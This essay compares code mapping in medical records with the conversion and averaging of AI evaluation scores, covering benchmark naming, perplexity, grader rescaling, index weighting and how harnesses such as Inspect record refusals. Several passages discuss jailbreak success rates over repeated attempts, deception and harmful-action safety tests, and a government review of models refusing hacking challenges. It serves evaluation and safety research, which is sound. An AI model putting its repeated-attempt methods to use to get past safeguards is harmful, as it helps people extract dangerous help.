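Refusing to map can also cause errors. American hospitals switched to ICD-10-CM in October 2015, and the original ICD-9 lists, left unchanged, missed up to 2.2% of patients, more than eight times the worst error from mapping with the hand-built lists.

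All of the errors that affected patients came from many-to-one mappings. For example, the definition of type 1 diabetes included the code for coma in type 1 and excluded the code for coma in type 2, but conversion turned both into the same code. The patient list produced after conversion still missed only 23 of 27,861 patients, probably because someone who has been in a diabetic coma usually has many other diabetes codes in their record, any of which is enough to put them on the list.

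A mapping does little harm if the researcher wants all of the merged codes or none of them, or if the record contains the same information elsewhere. Adapting the search by hand also helps a great deal, and took Hripcsak and colleagues between an hour and two days for each list. When they used a program to translate the lists instead, errors reached almost 10% for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. For rheumatoid arthritis, a program that also included every narrower term under each SNOMED CT code added about 25,000 patients to a group of fewer than 10,000.

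*Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* (2022) reports similar results for British records. For each of 257 diseases, the researchers replaced a list of Read codes with one SNOMED CT term and everything beneath it. Only 29 of the replacements selected exactly the same patients as the original list. About half had an F1 score above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match and both missed and wrongly included patients lower the score.

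The reassuring result has other limits. It covers nine conditions, most of them common. The team belongs to OHDSI and was testing OHDSI's own mappings, although it published its code lists for others to check. The team also concedes that it cannot rule out that the misplaced patients were the ones who would have mattered most.

A stable average can also hide a large change in one of its parts. In *Adaptation and validation of a coding algorithm for the Charlson Comorbidity Index*, Fortin, Reps and Ryan (2022) converted a standard score of how ill patients are, which combines 17 conditions, from its original codes to SNOMED CT. In one database of American Medicaid patients from 2013, the average score rose from 3.60 to 3.75, and both versions predicted deaths within a year about equally well. But the share of patients counted as having dementia rose from 8% to 11%, an increase of more than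 9,000 people.

The conversion improved the lists in some cases. Merging made the two versions disagree on 560 ICD codes, and clinicians judged 213 of those relevant to the conditions in question. Someone who only wants to adjust for general ill health can probably ignore the differences between versions, but a dementia researcher needs to take them into account.

Diagnoses of rare diseases lose more meaning in conversion than diagnoses of common ones. American doctors often choose a diagnosis from a commercial list of nearly a million detailed terms. In the usual route to OMOP, the hospital's system assigns an ICD-10-CM code to the doctor's term, and OHDSI's tables then convert that code to SNOMED CT. Philofsky, Mullen and colleagues, in *Maximizing EHR Semantic Meaning for Rare Diseases Utilizing a Direct Mapping Strategy*, compared this route with mapping the doctor's term directly to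 SNOMED CT. The two routes agreed for 68% of the 200 most frequent diagnoses but only 43% of 2,100 rare ones. The usual route converted Li-Fraumeni syndrome, an inherited condition that causes cancers, to "Genetic predisposition", although SNOMED CT has a code for the syndrome itself. Where the routes disagreed on a rare disease, reviewers who did not know which route had produced which result preferred the direct route's result 92% of the time.

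Similarly, when Stroganov and colleagues automatically mapped Read codes to ICD-10 through an intermediate vocabulary, SNOMED CT, 65.9% of the results were imprecise or missing, about twice the share for the direct tables. A benchmark score that passes from a paper to a leaderboard and then to a shared repository faces the same risk, since each publisher may shorten the benchmark's name a little.

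### What "MMLU" stands for

LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU in two harnesses that applied different scoring rules to the same questions. These results are hard to fit into the medical scheme because the two measurements are not equal and neither is a broader version of the other. The broader name "MMLU" covers both, so filing both scores under it is a many-to-one mapping.

By the test from medicine, this is harmful for someone who ranks models by their MMLU scores, but not for someone who only wants to know which models have one.

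AI evaluation results mostly lack the redundancy that protected the diabetes study. A patient with diabetes may have dozens of relevant codes, but a benchmark score usually has one name and nothing to check it against. Reuel and colleagues found that for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark in their collection, only one party had reported a score. They could compare scores from different organizations on the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for sampling error, and others may come from wrongly matched names. Still, a shared name is weak evidence that two scores are comparable.

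### A path instead of a name

Evaluation Cards replaces the single benchmark name with a path of five levels. Reuel and colleagues give the example "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH".

| Level | Meaning | Entry for the GPT-5 score |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection that presents several benchmarks together (optional) | Artificial Analysis |
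| Benchmark | One dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced math |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

In the original statement, "MATH" could refer to any benchmark in the family. The path specifies MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the much larger MATH benchmark, as presented by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It also specifies which part of those 500 problems the score covers and the metric, the share of correct answers. So GPT-5 answered 99.4% of the problems in that part correctly. Another model's score on the whole of MATH would be a result from a different test.

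The path has an advantage over a broader mapping because it keeps both the detail and the general category. An analyst can group all the MATH results for a rough overview and later examine a single split, much as a medical researcher can search SNOMED CT for heart failure in general or for one form of it.

One HELM record for GPT-4o contained scores on five benchmarks and their mean. Evaluation Cards splits this into six results, marks the mean as a summary and leaves it out of rankings and averages across the collection. This kind of splitting is safer because, unlike the three codes for V37.0, each of the five benchmarks had its own score in the source, so the converter did not have to infer anything.

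But two scores can share a path and still come from different tests. Three organizations have reported GPT-5 scores on MATH-500, ranging from 84.7% (LLM Stats) to 98.9% (Artificial Analysis). Reuel and colleagues think differences like this probably come from the test setup, which the path does not describe. The path might not separate the two LLaMA scores either, since both harnesses could reasonably call their metric "accuracy".

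A more detailed list of metrics would help. Evaluation Cards already lists HELM's "COT correct" for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, separately from plain accuracy. (COT stands for chain of thought, meaning the model writes out its reasoning before answering.) If every scoring rule had its own name, nobody would confuse the LLaMA scores, but many scores would have nothing to be compared with. Researchers choosing between Phecodes and SNOMED CT face a similar trade-off, and in both cases the right level of detail depends on the question being studied.

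### Matching names automatically

To decide whether two results measure the same thing, a program must be able to match different spellings of a name. Evaluation Cards keeps the known spellings in a table of aliases. The program first looks for the exact name. If that fails, it ignores capital letters and punctuation, so that "MMLU-Pro" and "mmlu pro" match. It then tries removing any of a few known endings. If nothing matches, it keeps the original name and passes it to a person for review.

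Reuel and colleagues checked random samples of the results by hand and found that the program had correctly matched 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. They had refined the rules on the same collection, so accuracy on new data may be lower. The error rate for benchmarks, more than one in five, is worrying because a wrong match can merge two different tests or make one test look like two. It is far above the error rates in Hripcsak's study, although those counted misplaced patients rather than wrong codes.

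Keeping unmatched names is a good policy. An unfamiliar model still appears in Evaluation Cards under its original name, so the worst result is usually a duplicate entry, which a reader can spot. In OMOP, by contrast, an unmapped diagnosis drops out of standard searches.

The list of endings that can be removed from model names is short because the team wanted to avoid merging different models. But it includes endings that indicate quantization, which means storing a model's weights with less precision to save memory. Most readers can treat a compressed copy as the same model, but this mapping is too broad for someone studying whether compression weakens a model's safety training, because it removes the distinction they need.

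### Versions of one model

Companies often update a model without changing its public name. Each fixed version is called a snapshot and usually has a date in its name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". Evaluation Cards files this snapshot under "gpt-4o", keeps the date in a separate field and also stores the original name. Readers can then look up all GPT-4o results or only those for the November 2024 snapshot.

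If a converter merged a model's snapshots and discarded their dates, nobody could see whether an update had made the model better or worse. Suppose a model complied with 2% of dangerous requests in its May version and 10% in its November version. A merged record might show an average of 6%, which is wrong for both versions and hides the deterioration. Or it might keep only the May result, which readers would take as evidence about the version now in use. Merging versions is probably the most serious mistake that name matching can cause in safety evaluations.

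Storing the date helps only if analysts use it, and experience with source values in OMOP suggests that many won't. A converter also can't restore a date that the publisher left out. If a score is reported for "GPT-4o" with no snapshot, the converter should leave the snapshot unspecified, because assigning the score to the latest version would be a narrower mapping and quite possibly a false one.

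Two results that name the same model family may come from different models. Reuel and colleagues cite MMLU-Pro scores for Llama 3.2 of 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact as an example of disagreement between organizations. But Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, and the example does not give the model's size. The 41-point gap could come from how the two organizations ran the test, or one of them may have tested a much larger model.

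## Putting scores on one scale

Two scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ in their unit, in whether higher is better, or in what they count. Simple arithmetic can remove some of these differences. Others are permanent, either because the conversion needs a number that nobody stored or because the scores measure different quantities.

### Laboratory units

Medical researchers face this problem with laboratory results. A lab can report blood glucose in millimoles per litre (mmol/L), which counts molecules, or in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), which gives their weight. Converting mmol/L to mg/dL means multiplying by 18 for glucose but by 11.312 for creatinine, a waste product that doctors use to check the kidneys, according to *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records*. The conversion therefore depends on which substance the lab measured, as well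 as on both units. A creatinine of 0.1 mmol/L is about 1.1 mg/dL, which is normal for many adults. Using the glucose factor by mistake would give 1.8 mg/dL, which suggests kidney disease, and a check for impossible values would not catch the error.

Units in laboratory records are often inconsistent or missing. *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD*, about an international kidney disease study, lists creatinine results in units from μmol/L to g/L. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* (2026) reports that units are missing or inconsistent in up to 14% of laboratory records in some systems.

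The share of records with no unit was much higher in the National COVID Cohort Collaborative, an American project that pooled patient records in OMOP format. Its table held over 3.1 billion laboratory records from 55 contributors, and Bradwell, Wooldridge and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing units and values of quantitative data elements*, found that 41% of the contributors' records had no unit. They grouped related OMOP codes into 52 variables that matter for COVID-19 research. For each variable they chose one unit, wrote a formula to convert every other unit into it, and had clinicians review the formulas. They then applied the formulas and deleted any result outside an accepted range. This harmonized 88.1% of the values that had units.

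The team inferred missing units from the values themselves. If a contributor had given no unit for any result of a test, the team used a standard statistical test to check whether that contributor's values had the same distribution as the pooled values from everyone else. For example, glucose results that cluster around 5 are almost certainly in mmol/L, and those around 100 are in mg/dL. The team inferred units for 78.2% of the records that lacked them.

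This recovery rate is impressive, but it depends on having thousands of values from the same source and on units that give clearly different numbers. An inferred unit is still a guess, so the converted record should mark it as one. Deleting out-of-range values may also remove a few real results from extremely sick patients.

AI scores have a simple version of the same problem. Some sources report a share as 0.83 and others as 83%. A leaderboard with hundreds of scores between 0 and 1 is clearly using fractions. But if a single paper gives a model's rate of harmful answers as 0.4, there is no distribution of scores to compare it with, and it could mean 40% or 0.4%, both of which are plausible for a safety test.

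### Direction, range and levels

A score of 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, and poor on a coding test. Every Eval Ever therefore has a field for whether lower is better on each metric. The source files of lm-evaluation-harness record whether higher is better, so the converter has to reverse each entry in this field. If it copied the entries unchanged, every ranking that relied on them would be in reverse order.

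The converter looks up a metric's minimum and maximum in a table of known metrics. If the metric is not in the table, the converter leaves the range blank, much as it omits an unknown temperature.

Some graders give levels instead of numbers. Every Eval Ever stores Low, Medium and High as 1, 2 and 3, with a list of what each integer means. The integers make sorting easy, but they also let people calculate averages, which treat the step from Low to Medium as equal to the step from Medium to High. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades companies rather than models, similarly converts letter grades to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. On that scale an A and an F average to a C, so a company with one excellent area and one failing area can look the same as a company with two mediocre ones. Whether the two companies are really alike is a question of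 judgement, but people can average the converted grades without discussing it.

### One loss, two perplexities

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. Researchers often use it to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability before seeing it. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of that probability, so less probable tokens have a higher loss. The software adds up the losses, divides by the length of the text and takes the exponential.

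The length of the text can be the number of tokens or the number of words:

- token perplexity = exp(total loss ÷ number of tokens)
- word perplexity = exp(total loss ÷ number of words)

Batzner and colleagues compared the two on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They state that the total loss was identical in both columns.

| Model | Token perplexity | Word perplexity |
|---|---|---|
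| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |

Suppose compressing Llama-2-7B raises its perplexity per token from 5.47 to 6.0. If a researcher measures only the compressed model and compares its score with the 8.79 that a repository lists under "perplexity" for the original, the compression will seem to have improved the model.

Anyone with both counts can convert one figure into the other. By the first formula, the total loss is the number of tokens times the logarithm of the token perplexity. Putting this into the second formula gives:

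word perplexity = (token perplexity)^(number of tokens ÷ number of words)

The conversion no longer requires the total loss, only the two counts or their ratio. A record that contains only the 5.47 cannot be converted, even though the software had both counts while it was running.

A standard tokens-per-word ratio would not help, because each model family splits text into tokens differently. If the total loss was the same in both columns, the scores imply about 1.28 tokens per word for Llama-2-7B and 1.05 for OPT-6.7B. OPT's perplexity is therefore twice Llama's per token but only 1.4 times Llama's per word. The per-word figures are fairer here because both models' losses are divided by the same number of words. Per-token perplexity is fine for comparing a model with its own compressed copy.

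The converter for lm-evaluation-harness keeps the harness's own names for word perplexity and for a version that divides by bytes. A program that groups scores by metric name therefore won't mix them up, and keeping the names separate has almost no downside here.

### Equal range and equal meaning

The most common way to put scores on one scale is linear rescaling. The new score is (*s* − min) ÷ (max − min), where *s* is the original score and min and max are the ends of the original scale. The result lies between 0 and 1.

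PyRIT, Microsoft's software for testing AI systems with hostile inputs, converts scores from different graders to a range of 0 to 1. One grader uses a Microsoft service that rates hateful, violent, sexual and self-harm content from 0 to 7. Others ask a language model for a rating from 1 to 5. According to the documentation page *Float-Scale Scorers*, PyRIT converts them all "so scores are directly comparable".

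The converted scores are comparable only in that they have the same range. A raw 4 becomes 4 ÷ 7, or 0.57, on the severity scale and 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75, on the five-point scale. Whether the second response is worse depends on what the people who wrote each scale meant by a 4, which the formula doesn't take into account. The top of the misinformation scale describes information that is "entirely false or highly deceptive". In another of Microsoft's examples, a 1.0 for insecure code goes to a login function that an attacker could use to run database commands. A plagiarism grader gives a near-copy of a sentence 0.69, which is a measured overlap between two texts rather than a rating. Nobody could say whether 0.69 for plagiarism is worse than 0.57 for hate.

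Even two graders that rate the same kind of harm may space their levels differently. To find out which severity corresponds to which rating, someone would have to run both graders on the same responses, and the relationship might well be a curve.

The differences matter most when a threshold turns the score into a yes or no, which PyRIT also supports. If a response counts as harmful at a score of at least 0.5, that includes severities of 4 and above and ratings of 3 and above. Raising the threshold to 0.55 changes nothing on the severity scale, but every response with a rating of 3 now counts as harmless. Someone who receives only the yes or no cannot recover the score to apply a different threshold.

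PyRIT's linear rescaling can be reversed if the ends of the original scale are known, and its severity grader also keeps the original value. Microsoft's example shows a severity of 3 stored next to the converted score of 0.43. The conversion therefore loses no information here, and the error would come from a reader who trusted the documentation.

Some rescaling loses information. In one of its tests, Artificial Analysis compares models' work in pairs and calculates Elo ratings, which are also used in chess and have no natural maximum. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company subtracts 500 from each rating, divides the result by 2,000, and changes anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. A rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25, but ratings of 2,600 and 2,900 would both become 1, and nobody could recover the original ratings from those scores. Because the ends of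 the scale are fixed, adding a new model doesn't change older models' scores, as it could if the scale ran from the worst model to the best.

### When attack success rates are comparable

Evaluators who test a model's safeguards often report an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this is the share of goals that succeed, although the name suggests the share of attacks. A goal is usually one harmful request, which evaluators may try once or hundreds of times before deciding whether it succeeded.

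If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A 5% chance per attempt becomes about 92% over 50 attempts, so an evaluator could correctly report either figure for the same system. The 92% figure is probably more relevant for the most dangerous requests, because it describes the risk from someone who keeps trying rather than someone who asks once.

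Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed single-attempt and best-of-many success rates. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for an older one. Their method counted as succeeding on a request if any of 392 responses succeeded, while the older method had one response per request. With 392 attempts, even a request with a 1% chance per attempt succeeds at least once 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, which medical journals would be unlikely to accept.

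Correcting such a comparison with the formula requires the success rate for each request, not just the average. Suppose two systems each comply with 5% of single attempts. In the first, every request has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt, so 92% of the requests succeed within 50 attempts. In the second, 5% of the requests always succeed and the others never do, so the rate after 50 attempts is still 5%. Any rate between 5% and 92% is also possible.

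Chouldechova and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models and collected 49 responses to each request at each of 49 settings. The average success rate for a single attempt stayed around 20% at most settings, but the success rate over 49 attempts rose with the temperature. At higher temperatures, more requests had a small chance of success instead of practically none, and a small chance on each attempt makes at least one success likely over 49 attempts. The team had to run these experiments itself because the existing logs were not detailed enough.

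Using the same number of attempts does not make two success rates comparable either. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. The choice of requests can make a measurement invalid. In one set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, they found questions such as how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A high success rate on such a set is weak evidence about safety.

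Putting scores on one scale can also fail because of the grader. The expected reported rate is the share of harmful responses that the grader catches times the true rate, plus the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags times one minus the true rate. In an example from the paper, two systems have the same true rate and the grader is equally accurate on both, but the reported rates differ by 14 points. The two middle rows of the table can be calculated from the other figures.

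| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful responses that the grader catches | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless responses that it flags as harmful | 16% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy of the grader | 80% | 80% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

An analyst who knows the grader's error rates for each system can reverse the calculation. For System A, (46 − 16) ÷ (76 − 16) gives the true 50%. But Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies rarely report a grader's performance separately for each model. That performance can differ between models. For example, Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their graders often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. Success rates can also differ because some evaluations keep refusals and crashes in the denominator and others exclude them.

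### How a current index is built

A composite index combines scores from different tests into one number. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests, one of which contributes two scores. Office work, coding, science and general knowledge each get 25% of the total weight.

| Score | Weight | What enters the average |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Elo rating, rescaled and cut off |
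| FrontierCode | 15% | Score for code changes, 0 if a change fails a blocking check |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Share of tasks passed |
| Terminal-Bench | 10% | Share of tasks passed |
| CritPt | 10% | Share of problems solved |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Share of correct answers |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | Share of correct answers |
| AA-Omniscience, hallucination | 5% | 1 minus the hallucination rate |
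| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Share of objectives completed, 0 for a task with a guardrail violation |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Share of answers that meet every criterion |

The table includes almost every kind of conversion discussed in this section. The company rescales one score, reverses the direction of another and applies pass-or-fail thresholds to several more.

The way Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index also changes quickly. Five tests that made up 54% of version 4.1, according to the weights published in June 2026, are no longer in the index. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced the models that do some of the grading, and scores rose slightly even though the tested models were the same. Claude Opus 5 then led with 63. If a repository stores that score as "Intelligence Index: 63" without the version, nobody should compare it with a score from November.

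### How an average hides a severe failure

In AutomationBench-AA, a guardrail is a rule the agent must not break while it works. One violation reduces the score for that task to zero, but the whole test counts for only 5% of the index. A model that violated a guardrail in every task would lose at most 5 points out of 100, and could make up for them by improving its FrontierCode score by 34 percentage points. This weighting is defensible in an index of intelligence, and Artificial Analysis says the index may not suit every use.

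Averaging is harder to defend in an index of safety. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, publishes a Risk Index from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes the index as the average of six tests, which cover help with dangerous virology questions, resistance to attacks on agents, overconfidence on exam questions, lying under pressure, strategic deception in text-based scenarios, and harmful actions in text adventure games. In late 2025 the safest model had an average of 33.6. A model could get that average by scoring 33.6 on every test, or by scoring 100, the worst possible result, on the virology questions and about 20 on each of the other five. Most people would consider the second model far more dangerous.

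If every test has a positive weight, a weighted average can rank a system that fails the critical test above one that does not, whatever the weights are. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a short proof. Let system A score 0 on the critical test and 1 on all the others, so that its average is 1 minus the weight of the critical test. Let system B get the same score on every test, slightly below A's average. Then A ranks above B, although A failed the critical test completely. With six equally weighted tests, for example, A averages 83% and ranks above a system that scores 80% on every test. Giving the critical test more weight makes such cases rarer but cannot rule them out.

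Averaging over graders can hide failures too. *aipsy-judge* (2026) describes a response that did too little about a risk of self-harm. Its average scores from several AI graders were passable for empathy and crisis handling because one lenient grader missed the danger.

Another problem with averaging safety scores is that models that do well on some safety tests tend to do badly on others. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of up to 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). A single underlying "safety" ability explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three abilities explained 77%. The team named these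 three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but acknowledges that the data can't clearly show whether there are two abilities or three.

Five of the eight benchmarks test refusal and only one tests over-refusal. A model that refused everything would presumably score close to 100% on the five and 0 on the one, averaging about 83% across those six. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model can raise an unweighted average simply by refusing more. The balance of safe and unsafe requests has a similar effect within a single benchmark. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) observes that a test with mostly safe requests favours a permissive model and one with mostly unsafe requests favours a cautious model, so the choice of mixture implies a judgment about which mistake is worse.

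*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) lets users score each request by its worst result instead of the mean. If a model responds safely to a request under four conditions (100 points each) and dangerously under a fifth (0 points), the mean is 80 and the worst case is 0. But the software then averages these worst-case scores over many requests, so one dangerous response can still have little effect on that average.

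The same dashboard can combine the safety score *s* with a capability score *c* as *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*, where the user chooses the weight *w*. The idea is that unsafe behaviour matters more in a more capable model. With *w* = 0.5, a model with a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 60 gets a combined score of 60, while an equally safe model with a capability score of 80 gets 42. That may be a reasonable measure of risk, but someone who saw only the combined scores would probably conclude that the second model behaved worse.

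### The case for indices

People still need summaries. Someone choosing between twenty models cannot weigh ten scores for each, and without an official index they will probably pick one familiar benchmark, which gives a single test all the weight. An average over several tests is less sensitive to luck on any one of them and harder for a developer to target. Artificial Analysis calls its index a more useful comparison of language models than any other metric. The company is promoting its own product, but it runs every model under the same conditions and publishes the weights, so a reader who disagrees with them can calculate a different average.

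*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* sensibly suggests using a composite score to rank only the systems that have met a separate minimum on each critical test. To support this approach, a shared repository has to include the individual scores, because they can't be recovered from their average. Anyone can then calculate the composite from them.

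## Recording refusals, crashes and false passes

Units and ranges matter only for measured values. Databases also have to record when a doctor ruled out a disease, when nobody entered a value, and when a test broke down. Conversion can make any of these records look like an ordinary fact.

### Diagnoses that doctors ruled out

German insurance claims mark outpatient diagnoses as confirmed, preliminary, resolved or excluded, where "excluded" means the doctor ruled the disease out. The disease code is the same in all four cases. If a patient with chest pain turns out not to have had a heart attack, the claim can contain the code for a heart attack with "excluded" in a separate field, and a converter that copies only the code will wrongly record that the patient had one.

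Finster, Moinat and Taghizadeh (2025), in *ETL*, avoided this when they wrote a conversion to OMOP for the German Health Data Lab, a national research database of insurance claims. Their program puts confirmed diagnoses in OMOP's table of conditions and excluded ones in a general table of observations, under the standard concept "Disorder excluded", so a search for patients with heart attacks doesn't find the patient with chest pain.

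With this solution, all excluded diagnoses share one standard concept, so an analyst can't tell from the concept which disease the doctor excluded. To find patients whose doctors had ruled out a heart attack, an analyst would have to search for the German ICD code in the source value, which standard OMOP analyses ignore. Preliminary diagnoses stay in the table of conditions with a separate status, so an analyst who forgets to check the status will count suspected cases as confirmed ones.

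Finster and colleagues had no access to real claims and developed the program on randomly generated ones, so they couldn't measure how many patients a careless conversion would have misclassified.

### What a zero can mean

In OMOP, the code 0 stands for "no matching concept". According to HL7's *Coded Field Mapping Principles*, part of a guide to converting FHIR records to OMOP, it means specifically that the converter evaluated the code in the original record and found no match.

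Actual conversions use 0 more loosely. In the German conversion, the status of a diagnosis becomes 0 if the original entry fitted no category or the field was empty. All German drug codes become 0 because no public table maps them to OMOP's standard drug vocabulary.

The original system may also have its own use for 0. In *Transforming and evaluating electronic health record disease phenotyping algorithms*, Papez, Moinat and colleagues (2021) converted the British records of about 500,000 people with heart failure to OMOP. Only 54% of the laboratory entries from general practice appeared to map successfully. But about 55% of the unmapped laboratory rows came from a single type of entry, and most entries of that type contained a 0, which in this system means "value not entered". Many of the apparent failures were therefore entries with no value to convert.

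These zeros only made the conversion look worse than it was. If a converter had passed them on as measurements, the patients would have had test results of 0, and any average of them would have been too low. AI evaluation software does something similar with refusals.

### How Inspect turns labels into numbers

Inspect, the harness from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), scores a run in three steps:

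1. A scorer (Inspect's name for a grader) reads the output for a task and usually labels it correct, incorrect, partial or no answer. "No answer" is for outputs with nothing to grade, such as an empty reply or a refusal that the scorer has detected.
2. A reducer combines repeated attempts at the same task into one value. By default it calculates their mean, for which it needs numbers, so it turns the four labels into 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.
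3. Metrics such as accuracy summarize the reduced values for the whole run.

By the third step, a refusal and a wrong answer are both 0. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* says that the default reducer erases the "no answer" label before the metrics run. According to UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, the reducer converts the labels even when each task has only one attempt and there is nothing to combine. One correct answer and one refusal reduce to 0.5, the same value as two partly correct answers.

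Whether a refusal gets the "no answer" label in the first place depends on the scorer. One of Inspect's built-in scorers looks for the reference answer in the output and labels the output incorrect if it isn't there, so "I can't help with that" would get the same label as a wrong answer.

Evaluators can also invent their own labels. Inspect recognizes common pairs such as "yes" and "no" or "true" and "false", but by default the reducer turns any word it doesn't recognize into 0. If an evaluator labels results "pass" and "fail" and keeps the defaults, a model that passes every task will get an accuracy of 0%. To prevent this, the evaluator has to give the reducer a rule for converting the labels. A rule for the accuracy metric alone is not enough, because the reducer runs first.

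OMOP's 0 for an unmatched code is at least an identifier that nobody averages. In Inspect, the 0 enters the average as a failure.

Malfunctions work differently. Inspect's policy depends largely on whose output failed.

| What happened | What Inspect records | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave a wrong answer or used the wrong format | Incorrect | Counts as 0 |
| The model gave an empty reply or a refusal that the scorer detected | No answer | Counts as 0 |
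| A grader model gave a verdict that Inspect could not read | Unscored | Left out |
| A connection failed, a container died or the scoring code had a bug | Error | Normally left out if the run continues |
| The task was outside the scorer's scope | No score | Left out, and not counted as unscored |

This division is sensible because a model shouldn't lose points when its grader writes something unreadable. But the number of tasks behind the average can change from run to run. In UK AISI's example of four tasks, one is correct, one is incorrect, one ends in an error and one has an unreadable verdict. The accuracy is 50%, calculated from only the first two.

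The evaluator's error settings also affect the reported accuracy. By default, Inspect stops the whole run at the first error, but evaluators can set a limit on errors or let the run continue however many occur. They can also have Inspect score whatever the model had finished when an error interrupted it. With that setting, if the third task in the example had crashed midway and the unfinished work had been incorrect, the accuracy would be 33%.

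Inspect gives evaluators several ways to avoid losing this information. A scorer can attach a standard reason to each result, such as "refusal", "no_response" or "grader_failed". The log keeps the scores from individual attempts, and the results include counts of scored and unscored tasks. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes a metric called frequency, which reports the share of each label as it was before the reducer changed it. Evaluators can also turn the reducer off.

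Most of these protections are optional or incomplete. Scorers don't have to give a reason, and the reducer can drop the reasons if they differ between attempts. If one attempt at a task is correct and another is unscored, the default reducer gives the task a 1 and counts it as scored. The frequency metric covers only attempts that received a score, so it omits crashes. A converter that copies just the average from an Inspect log will get a number in which refusals already count as wrong answers.

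### Three scores from the same run

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It gets 40 right and 20 wrong, refuses 25, and crashes on 15. A second model gets 40 right and 60 wrong.

| Rule | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Count every task | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% |
| Leave out crashes | 40 ÷ 85 = 47% | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% |
| Leave out crashes and refusals | 40 ÷ 60 = 67% | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% |

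The first model would score 47% under Inspect's defaults if the run continued after errors. None of the three figures is wrong. A company that wants to know how much work the model will finish should probably use 40%, or 47% if the crashes came from the evaluator's servers. The 67% is the success rate on tasks the model attempted and finished. It is a poor estimate for the other 40 tasks if the model tends to refuse or crash on harder tasks.

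Without assumptions about those 40 tasks, we can say only that the first model could have solved between 40 and 80 of the 100. The second model attempted all 100 and solved 40. A common record that contains only "40%" makes the two models look identical, and nobody can calculate the first model's range from it.

### Why a refusal is not inability

The difference matters most in tests of dangerous capability, such as whether a model can break into computer systems. Evaluators run these tests to find out what a model could do for someone determined to misuse it. A refusal shows only that the model wouldn't help with that prompt. A user may get help by rewording the request, and someone with access to the model's weights may be able to train the refusals away. If the 100 tasks were hacking challenges, the second model's 40% would be a fair estimate of its ability under the test conditions, while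 the first model's 40% would be only a minimum.

UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts from government tests in which nine models each made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking challenges. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, labelled B4, were suspiciously long, at around 800 messages. In these, 95% of the model's messages were variations on "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually sent these refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it used about 60,000 times in its 710 attempts.

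Each of these attempts would have looked like an ordinary failure in the success rate. UK AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve the tasks that B4 hadn't really attempted.

Refusals are also easy to confuse with related events. In the full study, another model, B5, used a stock refusal phrase in 10% of its transcripts and triggered a warning about the developer's usage policy in 31%. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter account of the same work, attributes a 10% refusal rate and a 30% policy-warning rate to two different agents. It doesn't mention the most serious problem in the full study, B4's refusals in 30% of its attempts.

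A converter can't reliably recover refusals by searching for key phrases. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) tried this after a model did unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. They found a few refusals by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but when they read transcripts, they found clear refusals that contained none of these phrases.

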